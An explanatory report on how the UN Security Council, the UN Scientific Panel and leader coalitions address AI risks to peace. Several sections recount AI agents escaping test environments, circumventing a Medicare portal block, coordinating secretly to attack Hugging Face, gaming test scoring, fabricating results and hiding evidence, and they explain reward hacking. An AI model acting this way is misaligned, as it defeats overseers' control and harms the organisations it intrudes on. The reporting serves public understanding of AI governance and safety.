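# International bodies and leader coalitions for AI peace and security

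## AI risks to international peace and the bodies that deal with them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become an international security issue because states use it in war, criminals and armed groups can use it too, and its makers do not always control it. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) since 2014. In 2023 they began discussing frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In September 2026 a group of presidents and prime ministers called for international control of these models. A few companies build them, most in the United States and China, but the damage can reach any country with a computer network or a hostile neighbour.

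No single institution is in charge of dealing with AI risks to international peace. Several kinds of body share the work, and they differ in their membership, their legal powers and whether they have any staff.

### Four routes to danger

On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member organ for peace and security, about three dangers of AI: battlefield use, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commerce and geopolitical rivalry, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. The list omits loss of control over AI systems, although Guterres had counted "runaway artificial intelligence" as an existential threat on 16 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. A division into four routes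 is more complete: military use, misuse by armed groups or criminals, loss of control, and a race between states. Disinformation falls under misuse.

Armed forces already use AI to sift intelligence and propose targets. Diplomats worry most about weapons that pick a target and attack it without a person's approval. One such attack may have happened in August 2026, when a Russian drone killed three Ukrainians, but the evidence is thin. Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, wrote in an email that the drone "autonomously made a targeting decision", and AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) adds only that it was "seemingly" using AI. Such weapons endanger peace even if this drone was not one of them, because if one hit a third country's troops, the state that launched it might not be able to show whether anyone had intended the strike, and the other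 side would have to guess. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist whom AsiaOne also quotes, wants the public to stop thinking about robots and ask who authorised the machine to attack, under what constraints, and who answers for the result.

AI can do skilled work for armed groups and criminals who could not recruit people to do it. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used its coding tool to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation, and that assumptions about cyber risk could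 go out of date in months, according to ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). When the Security Council marked 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001, its agenda included militants' use of AI and drones for recruitment and attack planning, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Police ordinarily handle extortion, but AI misuse becomes a matter of international peace when the victim is a power grid or a ministry and the government blames a foreign state, or when, in Guterres's example, a forged recording wrecks a peace process.

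Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A weaker form, in which people can still step in, is now fairly common. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes agents in these incidents breaking out of test environments, giving themselves extra privileges, making up results and trying to hide what they had done. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, for instance by browsing the web and running programs. Most such incidents stay inside one company, but they become international when an agent gets into another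 party's computers in a different country, as one did in Australia in June 2026.

A race between states is the least direct of the four routes. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to deploy systems before testing them properly, and fast systems leave commanders less time to question a warning. In a classic case that predates modern AI, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles on 26 September 1983 because its satellites had misread sunlight on high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide and correctly judged the alarm to be false. If he had had less time, or if software that acted on the sensor data automatically had replaced him, the same fault could have ended in a launch. Guterres had this sort of chain of events in mind when he called integrating AI into nuclear command and control a recipe for disaster, in a speech at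 the November debate reported in An ninh Thủ đô's *Tổng Thư ký Liên hợp quốc*. India's ambassador told the same meeting that incomplete or deliberately manipulated data could undermine decisions, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

The United States and China openly showed their rivalry at the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, science adviser at the White House, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new structures of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". These statements don't show that a miscalculation is near, but they do show why the two governments find it hard to agree, even though they have the most to agree on.

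### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Prime ministers now deal with loss of control over AI, once a research topic, in large part because of two break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT. The second break-in became public before the first.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that someone using powerful autonomous AI had attacked it, and it informed the police. Almost a week later, OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own system, which had got out of a test environment. Hugging Face said it took three days to notice the intruders and had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, which is also the source for the dates.

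On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, and two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to early accounts, the agents were looking for the answers to a cyber security test, but the investigators thought it more likely that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The two reports also describe attempts to hide or erase evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). Hugging Face's impression was that the agents did this badly.

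The Australian case did far less damage but is more instructive about governments. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending. The agent got around the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had seen patient records. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

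Then came the delays. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November:

- OpenAI's security team had the incident on record by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened.
- OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the next afternoon.
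- The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, as did Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that had opened earlier in the year.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company's response "was not good enough". He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. This is the more worrying admission, because it means a government did not notice an intruder in its own system. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents with its agents.

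Australia and the United States are allies, and nobody in the Australian government mistook the breach for an American attack. Between hostile states, the same traces on a server could look like espionage, and an email sent to a public inbox twelve weeks later would be too late to correct that impression. This is the argument for an incident channel, an agreed line through which governments warn each other of serious AI incidents.

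Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia), during the UN General Assembly. Two days earlier, he had been one of the 22 initial signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched. The call, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland (2026), mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". His office had known of the Medicare case for two days when the list of signatories appeared, but the dates alone do not prove that the case led him to sign. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council.

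### Who belongs, who can bind, who pays

"The international community" is too loose a term for the bodies that met in New York that week, so the table lists six kinds of body that deal with AI and peace separately.

| Kind of body | Who belongs | Can it bind anyone? | Staff and money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisation | States that have joined under its founding treaty | Sometimes, where the treaty gives it that power | A permanent secretariat; members pay dues | The UN; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
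| Summit series | Governments that the host invites, often with companies | No | None of its own; each host organises and pays | The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 |
| Leader coalition | Serving heads of state or government who sign up to a common aim | No | Usually none; the leaders' own offices do the work | The signatories of the Call for Control |
| Leader network | Former or serving leaders, as individuals | No | Often a small office that lives on donations | The Elders, which Nelson Mandela founded in 2007 |
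| Bilateral channel | Two governments | At most those two, if they make it a treaty | Officials whom each side already employs | The hotline between Washington and Moscow, agreed in 1963 |
| Network of national institutes | Government bodies that study and test AI | No | National staff and national budgets | The network that AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 |

Some bodies do not fit their row exactly. Three of the 22 signatories of the Call are foreign ministers, and one, Ursula von der Leyen, heads the European Commission, the executive of a union of states. The Call still counts as a leader coalition here because nearly all its signatories can give orders to a government. Members of a leader network lack that power. A former president can telephone a serving one, carry a message between enemies or publicly shame a government, but cannot instruct a ministry or put a bill before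 parliament.

International organisations vary more than the bodies in any other row. The UN Security Council can issue orders to states, while the General Assembly, where all 193 members sit, can mostly only recommend. The Call's signatories want governments to explore an institution that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA would be hard to match because it employs inspectors, who can enter nuclear sites under agreements signed by each state concerned. Their work is verification, which means checking by agreed methods whether a party does what it promised. No summit, coalition or leader network has inspectors.

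The institutes have no legal power, but their technical staff make them useful. They depend on others to involve them. On 19 September a member of the Australian minister's staff asked Services Australia whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute in the Medicare case. The agency's security chief said it had not, and the staffer suggested informing the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

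### Treaties, Council decisions and political commitments

The documents these bodies produce can have three kinds of legal force. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that consent to it, normally by signing it and then ratifying it at home. India and Pakistan never joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, so their 1998 nuclear tests did not violate it. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI treaty, that country would likewise not be bound by it.

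The Security Council can bind states that never agreed to the content of its decisions, because all UN members undertook in Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry them out. A finding under Article 39 that a situation threatens the peace allows the Council to use its strongest measures. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted after the attacks of September 2001, required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, without needing any state's signature or ratification. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision. Much of what the Council issues is weaker, such as presidential statements, which need the assent of all fifteen members and create no duties of their own. Even so, according to Global Issues, talks on the terrorism statement that members were due to adopt on 11 September 2026 were reportedly tense, partly because of its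 language on new technology.

A political commitment, such as the Call for Control, is a public promise by states or companies that is not legally binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the Call creates no agency, sets no capability thresholds (defined levels of AI ability at which an agreed action falls due) and establishes no testing regime. Its signatories want companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but only a parliament or other lawmaker can make testing mandatory. Leaders can make such promises quickly, and a leader who breaks one damages only their reputation, though that can matter. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states made promises on borders and human rights, was deliberately made a political commitment, and dissidents in the Soviet bloc quoted it at their governments for years.

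Treaties and Council decisions place their duties mainly on states, and usually affect a company such as OpenAI only through national law. Some critics conclude that leaders should start with national law. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He says the European Union and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and the laws against computer hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions. This argument is strong for a case like Medicare, where the company and the victim are known and the Australian government has been considering whether the breach broke Australian law. The argument is much weaker for a rival's army or a race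 between two governments, because no court at home can restrain a foreign state's weapons programme.

National law has been slow as well. The Australian inquiry recommended in October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced an AI safety regulator, as The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reported, and accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of AI-related cyber risks. The review proposed that officials consider a deadline for companies to report incidents of this kind. It contained neither a reporting rule nor a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

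## The UN Security Council and AI as a threat to the peace

The UN Security Council could in principle fill the gaps that national laws and treaties leave, because its orders can bind every UN member. It has held five formal meetings focused on AI since July 2023, but has not issued a binding order on AI.

### From a meeting to a binding order

In Article 24 of the Charter, UN members gave the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agreed that it acts on their behalf. This gives the Council enough authority to discuss an issue. To go further, it can use Chapter VI to investigate a dispute and recommend a settlement, which the parties are free to ignore, or Chapter VII to give orders. Before using Chapter VII, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

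After such a finding, Article 41 allows measures short of force, such as asset freezes and trade bans, which could cover advanced chips. Article 42 allows military force if the Council thinks milder measures would not work. The Council has no army, so it authorises willing states to use theirs. Article 41 also covers the interruption of "other means of communication", which some lawyers take to include digital networks, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council's work. On that reading, the Council could order states to cut a data centre off from the internet. Article 42 mentions only air, sea and land forces, so it is less clear that the Council could authorise a cyber attack.

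A substantive Security Council decision, such as declaring AI a threat to the peace, needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it by voting no. An abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural questions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. In January 2022, for example, Russia and China voted against a public meeting on the Russian troops massed near Ukraine, and the meeting went ahead with ten votes in favour. Similarly, the United States could not stop a meeting on AI by itself, but it could veto any resolution that came out of one.

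Most of the Council's meetings on AI have been debates or briefings, which produce speeches and a written record. A presidential statement carries more weight but is not binding. To tell whether a resolution is binding, lawyers look for a finding under Article 39, a reference to Chapter VII, and the verb "decides" rather than the weaker "calls upon". Council members also hold informal Arria-formula meetings, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who started them, where the Council cannot take decisions. Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings specifically on technology between late 2016 and early 2026, and nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings.

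### How the threat to the peace widened

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Security Council Report calls a decision that such a threat exists "fundamentally political rather than strictly legal", which gives the Council a lot of latitude. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1995 that the Council must stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter, but this limit rules out very little.

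The Council used to apply Article 39 mostly to a particular country or crisis. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, treated every act of international terrorism, including future acts, as a threat to the peace. The resolution, which has no end date, required states to outlaw the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, refuse them shelter and report to a new committee within 90 days.

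In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council found that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although there was no enemy and nobody had intended the outbreak. It called on states to send medical staff and lift travel restrictions, but ordered nothing. In 2020 it was more cautious about COVID-19, which it described in Resolution 2532 as "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from Chapter VI.

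The Ebola precedent is relevant to loss of control over AI, which may also be dangerous without a hostile state behind it. Resolution 1373, on terrorism, is the better precedent for misuse. But the Council has not always agreed to widen what it treats as a threat to the peace. In December 2021 twelve members voted for a resolution on climate change and security, and Russia vetoed it, arguing among other things that the Council was the wrong place for the subject. Russia has raised a similar doubt about AI. The resolutions on terrorism and Ebola were unanimous, so I think the Council could apply Article 39 of the Charter to AI easily enough if all five permanent members wanted to.

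### Resolution 1540 and what an AI version would contain

The most useful model for AI is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. A few months earlier, the world had learned that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had been running a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council feared that terrorists would be the next customers. Acting under Chapter VII, it obliged every state to do the following:

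- give no support to non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
- pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does;
- keep track of dangerous materials, guard them, police its borders and control exports.

A committee of all fifteen Council members, with a small group of experts, follows up by collecting reports from governments and recording in a standard table which measures each state has taken. It also puts states that need help in touch with states that offer it. It does not inspect anything or punish anyone. Nearly every state has reported at least once, but a report can list a law that nobody enforces.

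An AI counterpart could keep this structure and change the contents, roughly as follows.

| Duty in resolution 1540 | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No support for non-state actors seeking these weapons | No access for armed groups to models that help build them | Anyone can download an openly published model |
| Laws against making or acquiring the weapons | Laws against using AI to design them or to attack vital infrastructure | Police have to trace the user, often across borders |
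| Tracking and guarding dangerous materials | Tests of frontier models before release, and protection of their weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place |
| Export controls | Controls on exports of weights and advanced chips | Countries without chip factories fear exclusion |
| Reports to a committee on national measures | The same, plus a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents | The evidence is on the companies' computers |

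The experts and executives who briefed the Council in September 2026 asked for some similar measures. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Bengio's proposal would add more to existing law than Amodei's, because resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw biological weapons in private hands, however they are made.

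Openly published models would probably be the hardest issue to negotiate, because a duty to guard model weights would forbid some releases that China encourages. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged all countries to promote open-source systems, and he had unexpected support from one of the briefers, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue. Delangue said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

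Governments also objected in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for all the others. They could object more forcefully about AI, since most of them have no frontier AI company and little say over those that exist. Resolution 1540 left the permanent members' nuclear arsenals alone, and an AI resolution built the same way would leave their military AI alone. That would give them a reason to support it and might help it pass, but the resolution would do nothing about a race between states.

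### Three hard cases

If a company's agents break into a foreign government's system, as OpenAI's agent did at Medicare, the company has to answer under national law. Security Council Report explains that, for cyber attacks generally, the home state is responsible under international law only if the victim can show a real connection, such as control, funding or operational support, or at least that the state knew of the attack and tolerated it. There is no sign that the US government had any part in the Medicare case. A government that heard of many such break-ins and did nothing would find it harder to deny responsibility.

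The Council could discuss such a break-in, since any UN member can bring a dispute to it. In March 2020 Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States raised cyber attacks on Georgia in a closed Council meeting and blamed Russia, but the Council took no decision. The Medicare breach would have been an odd case for Chapter VII because the agent did so little harm. If agents shut down a power grid during a border crisis, the Council could find a threat to the peace without settling who was to blame, as it did with Ebola. It could then demand that the states concerned share their evidence. The United States could veto any measure against an American company.

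In the second case, a state trains a model that others think dangerous. It is clear who is responsible if the state runs the laboratory, and fairly clear if it licenses the company that does. No general rule of international law forbids training a model, but the Council can still act, because a threat to the peace does not have to be illegal. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran insisted was its right, and imposed sanctions when Iran refused.

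The Council was able to act on Iran because IAEA inspectors had reported on its enrichment and Iran had no veto. An accusation about an AI model would rest largely on the claims of rival governments. Such claims have been wrong before, as when US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the Council with faulty intelligence on Iraqi weapons in February 2003. The United States and China, which produce most frontier models, also have vetoes, so the Council could act against a dangerous model only if it came from another country that no permanent member wished to protect.

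The third case is an armed group that uses AI to build a weapon. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 require states to have laws that make the group's members criminals, and a state that sheltered or supplied them would be breaking its obligations. Whether the company that made the model is liable depends on national law and on how careful the company was. Resolution 1540 applies if the weapon is biological, chemical or nuclear, but even if it is a cheap armed drone, 1373 requires states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists.

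The Council is most likely to act when a terrorist group misuses AI. None of the permanent members wants such a group to succeed, and sanctions lists for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State already exist. India's ambassador called misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state actors "a matter of grave concern" at the November debate, ETV Bharat reported. Even when members agree in general, they can still argue over which groups to name. The tense talks on the Council's terrorism statement in September were partly about references to specific groups, according to Global Issues. Sanctions also tend to come after an attack or a discovery, and a group whose bank account is frozen still has any model it has downloaded.

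### The Council's meetings on AI

| Date | Convened by | Who briefed the Council | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Opportunities and risks of AI |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Guterres; the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun | AI and the maintenance of peace |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford University | Open debate on AI |
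| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Amodei; Delangue; Sam Altman of OpenAI | Frontier AI and loss of control |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Guterres | Conflict resolution and rapid technological change |

None of the first four meetings produced a resolution or a presidential statement. Global Issues' account of the fifth, published while ambassadors were still speaking, mentioned no text for adoption. The Council came closest to a decision on 21 October 2024, at a separate meeting on scientific developments. All fifteen members accepted a presidential statement, which Switzerland had pushed for, that such developments deserve more systematic attention. Attempts to follow it up with regular analysis from the secretary-general failed, according to Security Council Report. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and peace, which did not commit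 the Council as a whole. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement.

The American position changed most over these years. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting that his government had called. The British deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, praised the United States' "international leadership" on AI governance in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. Nine months later, under President Trump, Michael Kratsios told the Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute. He repeated this position in September 2026 but saw a modest use for the Council. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, so the Council should share good practice to help states build their own expertise.

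Russia's position has changed less. It warned against Western-led rules in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, and in 2025 it questioned how a theme as broad as AI relates to the Council's mandate. At the French meeting, its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI, that each state should set its own controls, and that talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Consensus would give every government a veto, which Russia already has in the Council.

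China told the first meeting that AI should not become a "runaway horse", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. In September 2026 it asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Fu Cong also demanded that technology giants "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", and that he promoted China's own initiative for global AI governance. In the remarks dpa-AFX reported, he did not ask the Council to make rules.

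France made the most direct case that AI is a matter for the Council. According to Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry. The paper calls the September meeting the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules within the UN. The United Kingdom took a similar position but looked beyond the Council. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and stronger cyber defences. He said his government would use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to work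 towards a single set of global standards.

In November Guterres asked for common methods of assessing frontier systems and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities have the greatest responsibility. The news reports mostly covered him and India, and gave little indication that any permanent member had changed its position since September.

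### New York University's diagnosis

Two weeks before the French meeting, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired*, a study of why the Council talks about AI so much but does so little about it. The study compares how the Council works with how AI is changing conflict in military operations, civilian life and peacemaking. It also compares the Council with the rest of the UN. The Council's founders designed it for threats with an identifiable author, but AI-enabled attacks can involve private companies, software that outsiders cannot examine and networks that hide who did what. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and regular talks on military AI, but the Council has no systematic way to use their work.

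The study identifies five gaps. The Council has no regular access to technical experts, and its work on individual countries addresses AI only occasionally. Its existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for an AI-enabled attack. It has done little to define when AI would amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. It also lags behind other parts of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and sanctions monitoring. The researchers recommend regular briefings, better use of existing expert panels and some clarification of Article 39 rather than a new Council body or agenda item, because the permanent members would not agree to one.

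The advice is sensible, but a lack of information does not explain why the United States refused any global rules on 23 September. The UN's scientific panel had just described the Hugging Face attack in detail, and the heads of both companies involved addressed the meeting. Better briefings might help with the next attack whose author is unknown. Clarifying Article 39 would help less, because a finding under it is political and a permanent member could accept the clarification and still veto the resolution.

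An informal expert group on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March, and it is the kind of repair the researchers had in mind. The group can give Council members a shared account of an incident before they argue about it, but it cannot make them act.

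## Shared evidence and talks open to every state

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where none of the 193 members has a veto, created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither body can order a state or a company to do anything.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution, 79/325, without a vote. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report, with shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cover only non-military AI, so the Panel can't assess autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

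An open call for members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to TradeArabia. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 names, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them as a single list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Panel nonetheless includes two Americans, along with two experts from China, two from Germany and one from each of 34 other countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

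The UN's technology office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. The Panel's press releases don't include its budget, but its first report has a page on donors, so UN dues are not its only funding. Those dues are unreliable. The UN ended 2025 with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid contributions to its regular budget, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026), and in April 2026 the United States owed most of the arrears.

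The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report puts the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel's members also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they make rules but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait for firm proof. The members said they broadly agreed with the text, though not with every point in it. The first full report is due in 2027.

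Governments discussed these findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. This can't be literally true, because nearly every state joined in adopting a recommendation on AI ethics at UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, in 2021. But most of the 111 had probably never taken part in a summit on frontier models. The founding resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement, so the meeting created no commitments. The next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027.

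### The brief on the Hugging Face attack

The Panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. The members asked what the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed about human control of AI, and whether the same mechanisms could do more harm in more capable systems. They consider control lost whenever people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if it has done no damage.

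The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research, and did not investigate for itself, according to the UN's page for its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported that the attack had also reached a research cluster inside OpenAI and that some agents had ended their own runs to help the others.

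Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the user intends), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The members drew two lessons, and the obvious one was that OpenAI had neglected basic security. Network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response all failed, according to passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*.

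The members found the second lesson, about training, more worrying. Developers train agents by rewarding them for a high score. If an agent finds a way to raise the score without doing the job, it gets the same reward, and the training strengthens the habit of cheating. Making agents more skilled does not fix this, because they also get better at finding loopholes and hiding them. Better security in the test environment would have stopped this attack but not removed the habit.

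In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". This goes further than the case allows, because if OpenAI skipped ordinary precautions, we can learn little from the attack about how well good precautions work. The brief itself is more careful. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it lists practices from aviation, nuclear power and cyber security as options without recommending any. Its best argument for international work is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

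Some critics accept the facts but reject the interpretation. *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, an essay in Social Europe, argues that the agents had no goals of their own. Between 30 and 40% of their test tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents broke out to complete them anyway, which the essay calls obedience. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to the words "misaligned" and "rogue" because they fear that investigators who study the model's behaviour instead of the managers' decisions will end up building OpenAI's defence for it.

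The first disagreement is partly about words. By the Panel's definition, an agent is misaligned if its actions serve an aim that conflicts with the user's intentions, wherever that aim came from. OpenAI clearly did not intend an attack on another company. The warning about liability is better founded, because "the AI did it" is a convenient excuse and a brief that makes no recommendations does little to stop companies from using it. But a training method can be dangerous and the company that chose it can still be responsible for the result.

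### What shared evidence can do

Supporters of the Panel expect that governments will argue less if they start from the same facts, that poorer states will get information they could not produce themselves, and that governments that ignore a danger will no longer be able to claim they were not warned. Guterres made the last point when he presented the July report with the words "The science is here", according to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

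This approach is modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closely related to the AI Panel and belongs to a series that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023. Bengio chairs both, so people often confuse them.

| | UN Scientific Panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
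|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN's weather and environment bodies |
| Who writes | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints | About 100 experts under Bengio | Hundreds of volunteer scientists for each report |
| Secretariat | The UN's technology office | The UK AI Security Institute | A small office in Geneva |
| Subject | Benefits, risks and social effects of non-military AI | Risks of general-purpose AI | Climate change, its effects and responses |
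| Role of governments | They appoint members but do not approve the text | About 30 name advisers, who comment on drafts | They approve the main summary line by line |
| Pace | Yearly, with briefs in between | Yearly, with updates in between | A full assessment every five to eight years |

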